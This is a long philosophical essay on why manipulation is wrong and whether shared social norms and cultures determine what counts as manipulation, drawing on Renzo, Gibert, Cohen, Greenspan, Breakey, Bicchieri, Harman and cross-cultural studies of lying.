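The most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it often does harm. Iago's plot leads to four deaths. Manipulation can also keep one partner subordinate to the other and lead to abuse, and in politics it can weaken democratic institutions. But hardly anyone claims that manipulation is wrong *only* because of the harm it does. A patient may object to the way a surgeon steered him even if the operation saved his life, and pointing out that nudges are good for people has not settled the debate about them.

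A broader argument from welfare avoids part of this problem. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong, one of which is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. If people usually know more about their own lives than those who want to influence them, a general rule against manipulation will protect their welfare, even though some manipulators know better. This is a sensible basis for a law, but it doesn't explain what complaint Tonya has if Irving was plainly right that she should stay away.

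Sunstein's other reason is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The appeal to autonomy is the more common explanation, and it underlies the widespread view in medical ethics that a patient's consent is not valid if a doctor obtained it by manipulation. But some manipulation seems to increase autonomy. Noggle imagines a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at reflecting on her own life. One can reply that the teacher reduces her autonomy briefly and increases it in the long run, which would explain why the manipulation is pro tanto wrong but justified. This reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks we should never reduce a person's autonomy to increase it later.

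Sarah Buss (2005) disputes the link with autonomy. She argues that manipulators do not take away their victims' power to choose, and usually rely on them to make a choice. She also denies that an autonomous person would want never to be manipulated or deceived. Manipulation and deception, she writes, are "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romance. People in love often, and perhaps unavoidably, behave in ways that deserve to be called manipulation. For instance, someone might wait a day before answering a message so as not to seem too eager.

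Buss's claim about choice is open to question. Othello chooses to kill Desdemona to punish her for being unfaithful, but she has been faithful. He can still choose, but he has lost much of his ability to achieve his aims, which is also part of running one's own life. As for romance, a defender of autonomy can say that the delayed message is not wrong because an autonomous person would go along with it, but would not go along with a suitor who hid that he was married. This is plausible, but the defender then concedes to Buss that an influence can be manipulative and still respect autonomy. Whether it is wrong depends on what the target would accept.

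Inferring a loss of autonomy from people's choices is also risky. In their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe some sales and marketing practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire suspects they do so because the customers' choices look too irrational to explain any other way. She accuses them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than themselves. Whether or not this is fair to them, someone who buys a thing that looks foolish to an economist may simply want it.

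### Using a person's own judgment

Another explanation starts from the fact that people who discover they have been manipulated say they feel used. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The manipulator does not care whether a reason is good, and a bad one may work better. Many philosophers connect this with Kant's principle that we should never treat a person merely as a means. But if respect for persons requires us to reason with them, it may forbid every appeal to feeling, including the host's kindness to her guest.

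Massimo Renzo's version avoids this danger because he does not object to emotion as such. A thief who takes your car uses your property for his own ends, whereas a manipulator uses your capacity to make decisions, arranging things so that you carry out his plan through your own deliberation. Kant considers this capacity central to our humanity, so Renzo thinks manipulation is an especially clear case of using someone.

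This fits Iago, but it applies less obviously to Irving, who manipulates Tonya for the sake of something she wants. Renzo answers that a well-meaning manipulator adopts the target's happiness as an end but does not treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her own ends. This is probably the best available account of why Tonya might resent Irving. It explains how he could wrong her without harming her, and without making her less autonomous in the long run.

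But honest persuaders also rely on other people's deliberation. Rick wants Valerie to consider his reasons and then make the donation his charity needs. Renzo has to say that Rick is different because he does not try to make her respond badly to her reasons. Renzo's explanation of the wrong therefore depends on his definition of manipulation, which may not fit cases of pressure. A parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone to get some peace may be responding quite well to the reasons the nagging has created.

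Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, denies that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect, even though he thinks its essence is to treat people as if they were machines. These two views can be reconciled. A man who asks a friend to count backward from a hundred during a panic attack, without explaining why, is working on her mind much as one might restart a computer, but she probably wouldn't think he had insulted her.

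Noggle (2025) offers a simpler explanation. He defines manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, so he holds that it is bad because mistakes are bad. He acknowledges the worry that this may not capture the victim's feeling of violation. A driver who takes a wrong turn because of a misprinted map has also made a mistake, and may lose just as much by it, but has no reason to feel violated. The badness of mistakes can explain why being manipulated is unfortunate, but it doesn't by itself explain why the victim has a complaint against somebody.

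### Looking outside manipulation

The objection to manipulation may come from the relationship between the two people. Greenspan draws on the idea of a moral community and shifts attention from individual agents to social relations. Galletti, in *Etica della manipolazione. Relazioni, contesti e norme*, also thinks a relational view best explains why manipulation is presumptively unacceptable. Such a view can take account of power. Greenspan notes that people have often recommended manipulation to women in particular, in a world where women could not pursue their aims openly. Len Bowers similarly says that manipulation may be "a low-key way of fighting back" for prisoners. A wife who needs her husband's permission to spend money and coaxes it out of him may be violating the terms of their marriage, but she has good reason to reject those terms.

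Gibert goes further and argues that nothing about manipulation itself makes it wrong. When a manipulator acts wrongly, she thinks, it is only because he violates some other right of his target. She gives cases in which one person worsens another's reasoning and, in her view, does nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties, so that the suits' high prices will make him willing to pay more for the rest. A lawyer calls a charismatic family man as an expert witness to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, and the opponent starts taking foolish risks. If worsening someone's reasoning were enough to make manipulation wrong, there would be something wrong with all of these. Parmer points out that the same cases threaten every theory on which manipulation is presumptively wrong, whatever role reasoning plays in the theory.

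Renzo and Parmer have both criticized Gibert's view. One of Parmer's objections concerns an example that Gibert discusses. Molly and Sue are friends, and both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights and needs one that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them.

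Noggle's worry is similar. Gibert has to find a violated right in every clearly wrongful case, and it should be one we had reason to believe in anyway. The case of Irving and Tonya shows how difficult this could be. If Irving lies to keep Tonya from going back to her partner, he violates her right not to be misled. But suppose he instead waits until she is tired and then makes her feel ashamed of missing her partner. Gibert could say that this isn't even partly wrong. Or she could say that Tonya has a right to make up her mind without such interference, but that sounds very much like a right not to be manipulated.

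Parmer also argues that Gibert cannot explain why people complain about manipulation so often. If Gibert is right, these complaints are never quite accurate, and people should instead complain about whichever right the manipulator infringed. This objection is less serious, because people often complain about the whole of what someone did when they object to only part of it. For example, a neighbor may complain about a party and mean the noise.

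His answer to her cases is more important. He points out that manipulative tactics in court and in negotiations are morally controversial, so we cannot assume they are innocent. Where they are permissible, he thinks the conventions of a competition can explain why. People accept these conventions because the contest produces something they all value, such as knowledge or enjoyment, and the conventions can make a tactic permissible that would otherwise be wrong. This explanation works well for basketball, where the opponent expects taunts and can taunt back. But a customer looking at ties has not entered a contest, and he may not know that the order in which he saw the goods affected what he was willing to pay. Either he ought to expect this sort of thing in a shop, or the saleswoman has done something slightly wrong.

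## How shared expectations change what counts as manipulation

If customers ought to expect a shop to show them its expensive suits first, the saleswoman who does so might not be manipulating anyone, rather than manipulating them with a good excuse. The same may be true of an applicant who wears a suit to an interview. Few people call this manipulative, partly because interviewers expect it.

The best evidence for this idea comes from pairs of cases in which the method stays much the same and the setting changes.

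- A poker player with a worthless hand bets heavily, and a friend folds a better one. The next day the player offers to sell the same friend a car, and hurries him by pretending that someone else wants it.
- A defense lawyer's closing speech leaves out the facts that suggest her client is guilty. A doctor who recommends an operation leaves out the facts that might put the patient off.
- A stage mentalist guesses details about a volunteer's late father from her age, her clothes and her reactions. A medium uses the same technique to convince a widow that her husband is speaking to her, and charges her for every visit.

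Most people would say that the car seller, the doctor and the medium manipulated someone. They would be slower to say it of the poker player, the lawyer and the mentalist. One explanation is that manipulation depends on shared norms:

1. People call a tactic manipulation in one setting but not in another.
2. What differs between the settings is what the people there expect and accept.
3. Hiding something from a person matters because it defeats these expectations.
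4. So when we call an influence manipulation, we are reporting that someone broke shared norms about influence, not describing a property of the tactic itself.

Hiding something cannot be enough to make influence manipulative, because poker players hide their cards and that isn't manipulation. Cohen points out that people have nothing close to a general duty to disclose their intentions. According to the norm argument, hiding something is a problem only when the other person could count on being told. Poker players can't count on being told each other's cards, but someone who buys a car from a friend can usually count on the friend not to invent a rival buyer.

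The argument would also explain why Irving's ten tactics differ so much. All they need to have in common is that Tonya does not accept being treated in these ways. Nagging could count as manipulation, along with Iago's lies, because people object to being worn down even when they can see it happening.

### Business as a game of poker

The best-known defense of a practice on these grounds is Albert Carr's 1968 argument in the *Harvard Business Review* that much of what looks like dishonesty in business is really bluffing, and that bluffing reflects no more on a negotiator's morals than on a poker player's. In a passage quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he says that in poker it is "right and proper to bluff a friend". Nobody expects poker players to follow the ethics preached in churches, and Carr thinks that business likewise has its own ethics. But on Carr's view a player with an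 ace up his sleeve is still a cheat, because the other players have not accepted hiding cards as part of the game.

The Theology of Work Project, a Christian organization that writes about ethics at work, summarizes Carr as claiming that bluffing is not deception, since everyone knows the rules of the game. This is stronger than saying that bluffing is excusable deception, and the norm argument depends on a claim of this kind. The Project is less sure that everyone knew the rules in the case of Philippe Kahn, founder of the software company Borland. Kahn wanted to advertise in *Byte* magazine but could not afford to. By his own account, he brought in extra people to make his office look busy and let the magazine's salesman glimpse an advertising plan with *Byte* crossed out. The salesman offered him credit. People who sell advertising know that customers haggle, but they probably don't expect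 a customer to fake a busy office.

Koehn (1997), in *Business and Game-Playing*, calls the analogy between business and games false. One difference is that people choose to play poker and can leave the table, whereas almost everyone has to earn a living and buy things. Carr's own argument weakens the analogy further. According to an outline of his article, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, he held that business people need practices like bluffing to survive or succeed. But if sellers who refuse to bluff go bankrupt, the fact that the rest bluff doesn't show that they accept the practice. Their customers may not have accepted it either.

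In *A Lie Is a Lie*, Sherwood describes a negotiation in which Zach falsely tells a customer, Abe, that other customers are interested and that his boss is firmly against a discount. Many people regard this as normal negotiating, and even those who condemn it mostly find it less bad than outright lies told elsewhere. The setting therefore affects how bad people think Zach's lies were, but someone can still consistently say, "He lied, but that's bargaining." Sherwood insists that they were lies. If people think about manipulation in the same way, shared norms may help to decide when manipulation is acceptable without deciding what counts as manipulation.

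### What a role allows

Greenspan thinks complaints of manipulation are about "unfair terms of social exchange", something like price-fixing. We normally let other people's reactions influence us. A colleague's alarm makes a problem seem urgent, and a friend's enthusiasm makes a job look like fun. Tom Sawyer takes advantage of this when he pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence, until his friends pay him to let them do it. On her view, a manipulator acts unfairly when he takes more than his share of power over another person's choice.

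How much power is fair depends partly on the relationship. A teacher who wants to interest beginners in her subject may hide her doubts about it and feign enthusiasm. Someone may cheer up a depressed friend by drawing attention to the good things in his life, without telling him the plan because that would spoil it. Greenspan thinks we give teachers and friends some license to do this, because part of their role is to move us in ways that argument can't. The police have less license. When one officer bullies a suspect to make him confide in a kinder officer, the suspect may have no reasonable objection if he has shown that nothing more straightforward will work. Otherwise, Greenspan says, the suspect can resent not being treated as someone who responds to reasons.

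Her account explains what is wrong with manipulation when something is wrong with it, and she says that she is not trying to define it. She still counts the teacher's pretended enthusiasm as manipulation, and she thinks people may manipulate each other unobjectionably in ordinary conversation by dropping hints or steering the talk to a favorite topic. Her account is therefore evidence that shared expectations affect whether the target has a complaint, but another argument is needed to show that they affect whether manipulation took place.

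Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, does put expectations into a definition, though only of one kind of manipulation. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him doubt her position. She believes that he would be wrong to draw this conclusion, so she deliberately does not mention them. Everything she tells him is true, and she sincerely believes what she is arguing for. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

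1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and that there are good reasons for it.
3. She knows of some accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this information out, because she is afraid that it would mislead him.
5. He has "no compelling reason to expect" that she will leave it out.

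The last condition excludes the lawyer, because jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some information from them. People also know that politicians and salespeople are supposed to argue for one side, and that nobody in a bitter quarrel will help an opponent. A scientist's audience can hardly expect her to bring up conspiracy theories. Someone who knows that he is not hearing everything can look for the rest elsewhere or decline the conversation.

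Breakey also explains that a persuader has reason to hide that she is arguing for one side, because people are more convincing when they seem to be giving a full and frank account. A persuader who leaves things out while seeming frank breaks what the communication scholar Richard Johannesen called an "implied agreement" with the listener. Rinofner-Kreidl (2015), in *Epistemic Authority and Manipulation*, similarly holds that manipulation requires the manipulator to conceal "the real nature of their interaction". This is probably the best way to understand the claim that hiding things matters because it defeats expectations. A poker player hides his cards but not the fact that he is playing poker, whereas Bob does not know what kind of conversation he is having.

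Sometimes neither person is sure which expectations apply. A doctor may think it obvious that she should discuss only medical evidence, but her patient knows she needs his informed consent and may assume she will mention anything he would find relevant. Newspaper columnists often have a clear political position, but unlike lawyers they don't have to defend it, and the fair-minded ones discuss good arguments against it. If you need a car and your best friend sells them, you may expect him to speak as a friend, while he thinks you realize he is also doing his job.

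In such cases Breakey sides with the target. If you had reason to expect frankness, your friend may have manipulated you, even if he thought his role was obvious. This protects people who misread a situation for good reasons, but it also means your friend could manipulate you without being able to tell. Noggle, who wanted people to be able to recognize their own manipulation, would presumably not like this result. Perhaps the friend should at least have noticed that his role was unclear and told you he gets a commission.

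### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen gives shared norms a larger part in deciding what manipulation is. Sunstein suggests that influence is manipulative if it does not *sufficiently* engage people's capacity for reflection. Cohen argues that how much is sufficient depends on "prevailing norms". He doubts any definition could capture the huge body of everyday practice these norms belong to.

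Cohen supports this with two stories about the same advice. In one, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he tells her, truthfully, that some people who could help her career will be there. He hopes she will bring a friend of hers whom he wants to date. Cohen thinks David does not manipulate her. In the other, David brings up the party himself, knowing that Dina is interested in him. He gives her the same advice from the same motive, but now Cohen thinks he does manipulate her. David's motive matters more when he starts the conversation, and an invitation from him suggests something to Dina that networking advice would not.

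He also describes two people who realize early in a date that they aren't suited to each other. They can't leave yet, so they fill the time by explaining abstract ideas with careless arguments. Each goes home with a few new beliefs that rest on bad reasons. Neither has manipulated the other, because both wanted only to avoid an awkward silence.

If no definition can capture these judgments, we need another explanation of how people make them. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, says that we recognize manipulation by a kind of perception. Most influence combines argument with tone, timing and emotion, and we find this unremarkable. If the details change enough, we begin to see one person as operating the other like a machine, which Cohen calls "mechanification".

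In another chapter of the same book, *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, Cohen lists ten features that help to create this impression. They are the kind of intention the influencer has, the intensity of that intention, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, a lack of transparency, the effect on the target, acting for one's own sake, using the target as a pawn in a larger plan, and a "low baseline expectation of influence". The last means, roughly, that an influence looks more manipulative the less we would expect it in that situation. None of the ten is necessary, and different cases of manipulation combine different features. The more of them a case has, the more typical it is. Philosophers call this a cluster concept.

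The medium has nearly all of these features. She influences the widow's thinking, exploits her grief, hides her method and does it for money, and the widow expects none of this from someone she trusts to pass on messages from her husband. The mentalist also influences a volunteer's thinking and hides his method. But he doesn't exploit her grief, or at least he shouldn't, and she knows she is watching a trick. On the cluster account, the medium is a typical manipulator and the mentalist is at most a marginal one.

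This account fits the cases well, but it supports the norm argument less than it seems to. The audience's expectations are only one of several differences between the medium and the mentalist, so even if we call only one of them a manipulator, those expectations may not be the whole reason. Cohen also doesn't think that a practice stops being manipulation once people accept it. He says that lawyers manipulate jurors and "could hardly do their job well otherwise".

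The metaphor also leaves disagreements hard to resolve. If Dina says David was operating her like a machine and he says he was only being helpful, they can go through the ten features. But the list does not specify how much each feature counts, so they may agree about every feature and still see the conversation differently.

### Expecting that people will, and accepting that they may

The norm argument uses "expect" in two senses. "I expect it will rain" is a prediction, but a parent's "I expect you home by ten" is a demand. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri builds this distinction into her account of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She calls beliefs about what other people will do "empirical expectations" and beliefs about what other people think one ought to do "normative expectations". People follow a social norm only if they have both. Carrying an umbrella in the rain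 is not a social norm, because people would do it whatever others did or thought.

Applied to influence, this gives four combinations.

| Case | Does the target expect that it will happen? | Does the target accept that people may do it? | Would most people call it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poker player bluffs | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A used-car salesman invents another buyer | Yes | No | Yes |
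| A friend invents another buyer | No | No | Yes |
| A friend gives a good argument that nobody saw coming | No | Yes | No |

In all four cases, people use the word "manipulative" for influence they don't accept, whether or not they predicted it. Customers at a used-car lot half expect tricks but don't accept them, so the salesman manipulates them if a trick works. A surprising argument departs from what people expected, but it isn't manipulative because they accept being persuaded by arguments. These two cases are problems only for a version of the norm argument that is about prediction.

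An example from Greenspan suggests the same thing. An administrator always asks for your agreement just before you have to teach, and he looks agitated, as if the matter could not wait. After a while you see the pattern and stop agreeing on the spot, but he still manages to unsettle you. You can now predict what he will do but have never accepted it, and Greenspan thinks you still have a complaint.

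Breakey's definition may be vulnerable here, because it depends on whether the target has reason to expect that the persuader *will* leave something out. Suppose the salesman never lies but mentions a car's accident record only if someone asks. If he is notorious for this, his customers have a compelling reason to expect it, so by this definition he does not rationally manipulate them. Breakey accepts that rational manipulation does not occur where we routinely expect people to be less than frank, and adds that such conduct may still be wrong for other reasons. Still, it is odd that a salesman could clear himself of manipulation by becoming better known for withholding information, since his reputation helps customers protect themselves but does not mean they have given him permission.

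Practices that people predict but do not accept can also last a long time. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009), participants decided how to divide money with a stranger. When what others did conflicted with what others approved of, participants' choices matched their beliefs about what others did. If salespeople behave similarly, a tactic could spread through the trade even though nearly everyone in it disapproves, because each thinks the others use it.

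So the norm argument is much stronger if it is about acceptance, but this version faces a more serious counterexample. At a funeral, a guest gives the widow a series of sound arguments that there is no life after death. He breaks a norm about influence that everyone there accepts. He is cruel, but he isn't manipulating her. The friend who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop is a milder case of the same kind. Breaking an accepted norm about influence is therefore not enough to make influence manipulative.

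One could reply that only some norms about influence matter, such as those that protect a person's ability to make up her own mind. This is the best reply available, and it explains why the funeral guest does not manipulate the widow, since he leaves her free to think about his arguments. But to say which norms protect that ability, we have to say what kinds of influence threaten it. We would probably mention misleading people, wearing them down and exploiting their weaknesses, and whether a tactic does these things is a property of the tactic. Manipulation would then be a breach of norms that forbid tactics with certain properties, so it would be false to conclude that it is a breach of norms *rather than* a property of the tactic.

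One of Cohen's cases may support the norm argument less than it seems to. Cohen says that societies have rules about who may rebuke whom, for what, and for how long, and that someone who "rubs it in" can be manipulative even if the other person did wrong and ought to feel guilty. If so, guilt can be fitting and still result from manipulation, because of how it was produced. But the rebuker's motive seems to matter too. If he goes on about the offense to get the other person to agree to a favor, he is exploiting the guilt, and "manipulative" seems right. If he simply enjoys going on about it, he breaks the same rule, but most people would call him self-righteous instead.

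### What else differs between the settings

Someone could deny that the paired cases involve the same tactic. A heavy bet in poker doesn't tell anyone that the player has good cards. But when a doctor recommends an operation, her patient will normally assume she has mentioned the main risks, so she misleads him if she has left some out. Jurors don't assume that a lawyer has mentioned everything. On this view, the doctor manipulates her patient and the lawyer doesn't manipulate the jurors, because only the doctor misleads anyone.

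A defender of the norm argument can reply that this concedes the main point. The doctor's silence misleads her patient only because of what people expect from doctors, so we cannot describe what she did to him without mentioning those expectations. That is correct, but it is compatible with theories such as Noggle's, on which manipulators make people's beliefs or feelings fall short of standards of reasoning. Expectations help to explain how the patient came to have a false belief about the risks, but a false belief is a mistake in any society. Expectations would then affect manipulation in roughly the way that traffic rules affect dangerous driving. Traffic rules make driving on the left dangerous in France and safe in Britain, even though "dangerous" does not mean "against the rules".

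People may also use the word "manipulation" in the accepted settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, treats actors and athletes as manipulators who do nothing wrong. On this view, the poker player manipulates his friend both at the table and in the car sale, but only the car sale is objectionable. This fits English usage, since "She manipulated everyone at the table" can be high praise for a poker player.

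A defender can reply that this use of the word is a figure of speech, as when a sports reporter says that one team murdered another. That may be true, but it would be hard to show. A better reply is that nobody would call smiling at a clerk manipulation, even harmless manipulation, although a salesman's practiced smile might well be manipulative. So expectations may affect the use of the word in some cases and only the moral verdict in others. The paired cases are good evidence that shared norms change what people are permitted to do to each other, but weaker evidence that norms change what counts as manipulation. Someone with a condemning definition will find it hard to tell these two effects apart.

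Even when we call one-sided influence manipulative in one setting and not in another, something other than expectations may explain the difference. Jurors hear from the other side, and the judge can correct a lawyer who goes too far. A patient often hears from only one doctor and is probably frightened. To separate these factors, suppose everyone in a town knows that its surgeons are paid per operation and mention only the benefits. Patients there would expect one-sided advice as much as jurors do, but no one would give them the other side. Many of us would still call the surgeons manipulative.

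One can answer that people accept one-sided speeches in court because of these protections, whereas patients in the imaginary town can predict what their surgeons will do but have no reason to accept it. This seems right, and it makes the norm argument more plausible by explaining why people accept some practices and resent others. Parmer's point about contests is similar. Poker players want their opponents to hide their cards because the game would be pointless otherwise, but a car buyer gains nothing when the seller invents a rival buyer.

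### Consent, and rules that suit one side

If people accept a practice for good reasons, their consent may be what matters, and shared norms may only be evidence of it. Poker players agree to play a game that includes bluffing, and a mentalist's customers buy tickets. Breakey's first objection to rational manipulation is that it disregards the other person's consent. He thinks it fails a "sunlight test" because it would not work if that person understood and agreed to what was going on.

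But consent is often missing where nobody complains of manipulation. Jurors do not volunteer, and the clerk has not agreed to be smiled at. Consent also depends on norms. A player who sits down at a poker table agrees to be bluffed only because the rules of poker allow bluffing. The same people meeting to discuss a household budget would not have agreed to be bluffed. So besides being evidence of consent, norms partly determine what someone consents to when he joins in without saying anything.

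Still, players can follow a game's norms without everyone at the table having consented to them. Suppose a newcomer to poker thinks that a large bet is a promise of good cards, and the others notice this and take his money. They have followed the norms of poker, so the norm argument implies that they did not manipulate him. He has not consented to bluffing, though, because he does not know about it. It seems clear that they took advantage of him, and it would not be strange to say they manipulated him. A defender of the norm argument could say that the relevant norms include a rule against exploiting beginners, which many card players would accept. But whether they manipulated him should not depend on whether this particular group has such a rule.

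A similar problem arises when the people who benefit from a norm are the ones who imposed it. Greenspan describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as an alternative to a worse one he could have assigned. A student told her about another workplace, where employees also had to speak as if they had volunteered for the jobs they took on. In a third example, members of a university department announce how they will vote before they hold a secret ballot, which helps the department reach consensus but makes dissent harder. Everyone in these places knows the local rules, and nearly everyone follows them.

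Bicchieri's account helps explain how such rules survive, because people can be wrong about what others want them to do. Each employee might privately dislike having to "volunteer" but assume that his colleagues don't mind. The office would then have a norm that only the boss approves of. If manipulation were simply a breach of shared norms, the boss would not be manipulating anyone, and an employee who openly complained would be breaking the norm.

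The best response is to count only norms that people would accept if they could discuss them freely and on fair terms. This fits Greenspan's explanation of what is wrong with the boss, which is that he keeps the terms of the exchange "off the bargaining table", so that his employees cannot easily challenge them even if they see what he is doing. But this response replaces the fact of which norms a group shares with a judgment about which norms are fair. "Manipulation" would then mean something like a breach of fair terms, which comes close to a condemning definition. Wood's objection would apply, since we would have to decide whether the boss was being unfair before we could say that he had manipulated anyone.

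A less demanding version of the test would be whether people subjected to a practice can object to it without being penalized. This is largely a factual question. Poker players can propose a different game, whereas an employee who refuses to say that he volunteered may get the worse task. That risk would not prove that the boss manipulates his staff, but it would make their compliance poor evidence that they accept how he treats them. The test works less well for people who have never thought of objecting. Someone who grew up with a practice may sincerely accept it and be free to complain about it, but may never have considered that people could treat each other differently.

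## Whether the line differs between cultures

In taarof, an Iranian form of courtesy, people honor each other with offers and refusals that they often don't mean literally. For example, when a dinner guest in Tehran gets up to leave, her host might beg her to stay, saying that it is far too early, she has hardly eaten anything, and he will be heartbroken if she goes. She answers that she has troubled him enough already. After a few rounds of this, she leaves, and they part on excellent terms.

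In Leeds, another host says the same things to a guest who has to catch an early train. She can't see how to leave without hurting him, so she stays until one in the morning and resents it all the next day. She might tell a friend that he guilt-tripped her.

The claim that what counts as manipulation depends on culture can mean three different things, and the two dinners are good evidence for only one of them.

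### Words, conventions and relative truth

The most modest claim is that people in different cultures may apply "manipulation", or whatever word translates it best, to different things. They could do this without disagreeing, just as the British and the Americans use "football" for different games and neither is mistaken. The dinners don't show a difference of this kind, because if Iranians don't call the host in Tehran manipulative, people from Leeds who understood what he was doing probably wouldn't either.

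T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes another possibility, which he calls "parametric universalism". Moral principles are the same everywhere on this view, but what they require depends partly on local circumstances, including conventions. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, points out that drivers in England and France ought to keep to different sides of the road, but may all be subject to a single principle of following local law and custom. He thinks differences in politeness, family responsibility and property may come from custom in the same way. Differences in punctuality may too, and guests who arrive at different times could all be showing consideration for their hosts. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a set of norms in which a guest in Sudan shows respect for the host's preparations by arriving on time, while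 in Chile it is acceptable to be slightly late for a social gathering.

Pruss (2021), in *Has cultural relativism about norms of etiquette really been established?*, imagines a philosopher who argues that the norms of assertion differ between cultures because the English should say "It's snowing" only when it is snowing, whereas the French should say "Il neige" only when it is snowing. The philosopher overlooks that both rules follow from the same rule against asserting what isn't true.

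The departing guest is a similar case. One principle is that we should not get our way by making people feel guiltier than they have reason to. In Tehran, "I'll be heartbroken" means something like "You are welcome here", and a guest who understands this feels honored. In Leeds, a guest would take the same words to mean that she is about to hurt someone, so only the host in Leeds breaks the principle. Whether a host breaks it depends on the setting, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Kagan makes the same point about diet in *Answering Moral Skepticism*. Someone short of calcium should eat plenty of dairy products and someone who is lactose intolerant should avoid them, yet there is a right answer for each.

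A case for relativism needs an example in which the words mean the same thing to everyone. Suppose the guest is visiting her uncle, who really wants her to stay and is not just performing a ritual. He tells her, truthfully, how much he did for her when she was small and how empty the house will be. She feels terrible and misses her train. Her relatives say that an uncle may ask this of a niece and that she ought to feel bad about leaving early. Her friends say that he manipulated her. Both sides know what he said, what he meant and how she felt. A relativist holds that each verdict may be correct relative to the norms of the group that gives it, and that neither is correct in any further sense.

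For such a case, Harman requires two judgments that really conflict, are about the same particular act, and are both fully correct, so borderline cases don't count. The dinners in Tehran and Leeds are separate acts, and one person could approve of the first host and complain about the second without contradicting herself. Ritual courtesy is therefore a poor example to cite for relativism about manipulation.

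Many people who call themselves relativists seem to believe in a universal rule that everyone should follow the norms of the place they are in. Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, calls this "absolutist relativism", because it rests on a few principles that are not relative to anything. He thinks it is a coherent account of etiquette but not a plausible one of morality. It makes sense to follow local custom about slurping noodles, but a new manager at a company where everyone makes junior employees doubt their own memory should not join in just because it is normal there.

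Relativism would also affect the word "manipulation" differently depending on whether we use a neutral or a condemning definition. On Klenk's neutral definition, the label depends on the uncle's attitude to his niece's reasons, which is a fact about him whatever her relatives or friends think. Relativism could then affect only whether he did anything wrong. On a condemning definition, relativism about wrongness makes the label relative too. Noggle's definition is in between, because it depends on how much guilt is fitting. If that varies between cultures, and not only because families make different promises, then his definition could give different verdicts in different places even though it never mentions wrongness.

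### Harman's bargain and Wong's limits

Harman's 1975 paper *Moral Relativism Defended* defends relativism only about "inner judgments", which say that someone ought or ought not to have done something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), Harman thinks such a judgment implies that the person judged has reasons that could motivate him, and that people are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly agreed with others about how to act. An inner judgment therefore makes sense only among people who share an agreement. For example, Harman thought it odd to say that Hitler "ought not" to have ordered the extermination of the Jews, as though this were an ordinary lapse, although we can call him evil.

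On this account, the niece's friends may say that her uncle is selfish or frightening. But if he never took part in an agreement against guilt trips, they can't properly say that he ought not to have used one. Many readers will find this too lenient, since the uncle doesn't come from a wholly different moral culture and might recognize the tactic at once if his sister used it on him.

Harman also thought the idea of an agreement explains why people regard harming others as much worse than refusing to help them. Everyone benefits from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would gain little from a strict duty to help, so the parties settle for a strict rule against harm and a weak duty to help. By the same reasoning, a society might settle on a strict rule against fraud and a loose one against charm, since charming people would have something to lose from a stricter rule. This is a believable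 account of where norms come from, and it means that they partly reflect who was in a position to bargain.

David Wong (2023) defends a more moderate version in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*. He argues that there is no single true or most justified morality, only a "bounded plurality" of them. Moralities develop because people need to cooperate and to keep their own motives in some order, and a morality that does these jobs badly isn't justified. Within those limits, some traditions put more weight on relationships and community, and others on individual rights and autonomy.

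Every adequate morality will presumably forbid what Iago does to Othello, because no group could cooperate for long if its members were free to treat one another that way. But a tradition that values family ties very highly may let the uncle press his niece harder than one that values her independence, and both traditions may be adequate. Even on Wong's view, then, cultures would disagree mostly about the use of guilt, deference and persistence, and much less about fraud.

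### What researchers have measured

The most useful evidence is about lying, because some researchers have asked people both what they call a lie and what they think of it. For *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling* (1997), Lee, Cameron and colleagues told stories to 120 Chinese and 108 Canadian children aged seven, nine and eleven. In some stories, a child does a good deed and then admits or denies it when the teacher asks who did it. Chinese children rated the modest lie more favorably than Canadian children did, and admitting the deed less favorably. When the child had done something bad, both groups approved of confessing and disapproved of lying.

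In a later study, *Cross-Cultural Differences in Children's Choices, Categorizations, and Evaluations of Truths and Lies*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2007) separated the two questions, using stories in which a lie would help a group and harm an individual, or the reverse. Most children in both countries called the lies lies and the truths truths, but the two countries' children differed in which lies they would tell and how bad they thought each one was. If people apply the word "manipulation" the way they apply "lie", those from different cultures may largely agree about who manipulated whom but disagree about whether it matters.

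But "lie" may not mean the same thing everywhere. The anthropologist Eve Danziger (2010), in *On Trying and Lying*, reports that Mopan Maya speakers in Belize blame someone for a false statement as they would for a lie, even when that person believed it. Noggle's comparison between manipulating and lying assumes that a sincere speaker isn't lying, so people who judge false statements without regard to sincerity might say that even a sincere fanatic manipulates the neighbors he frightens.

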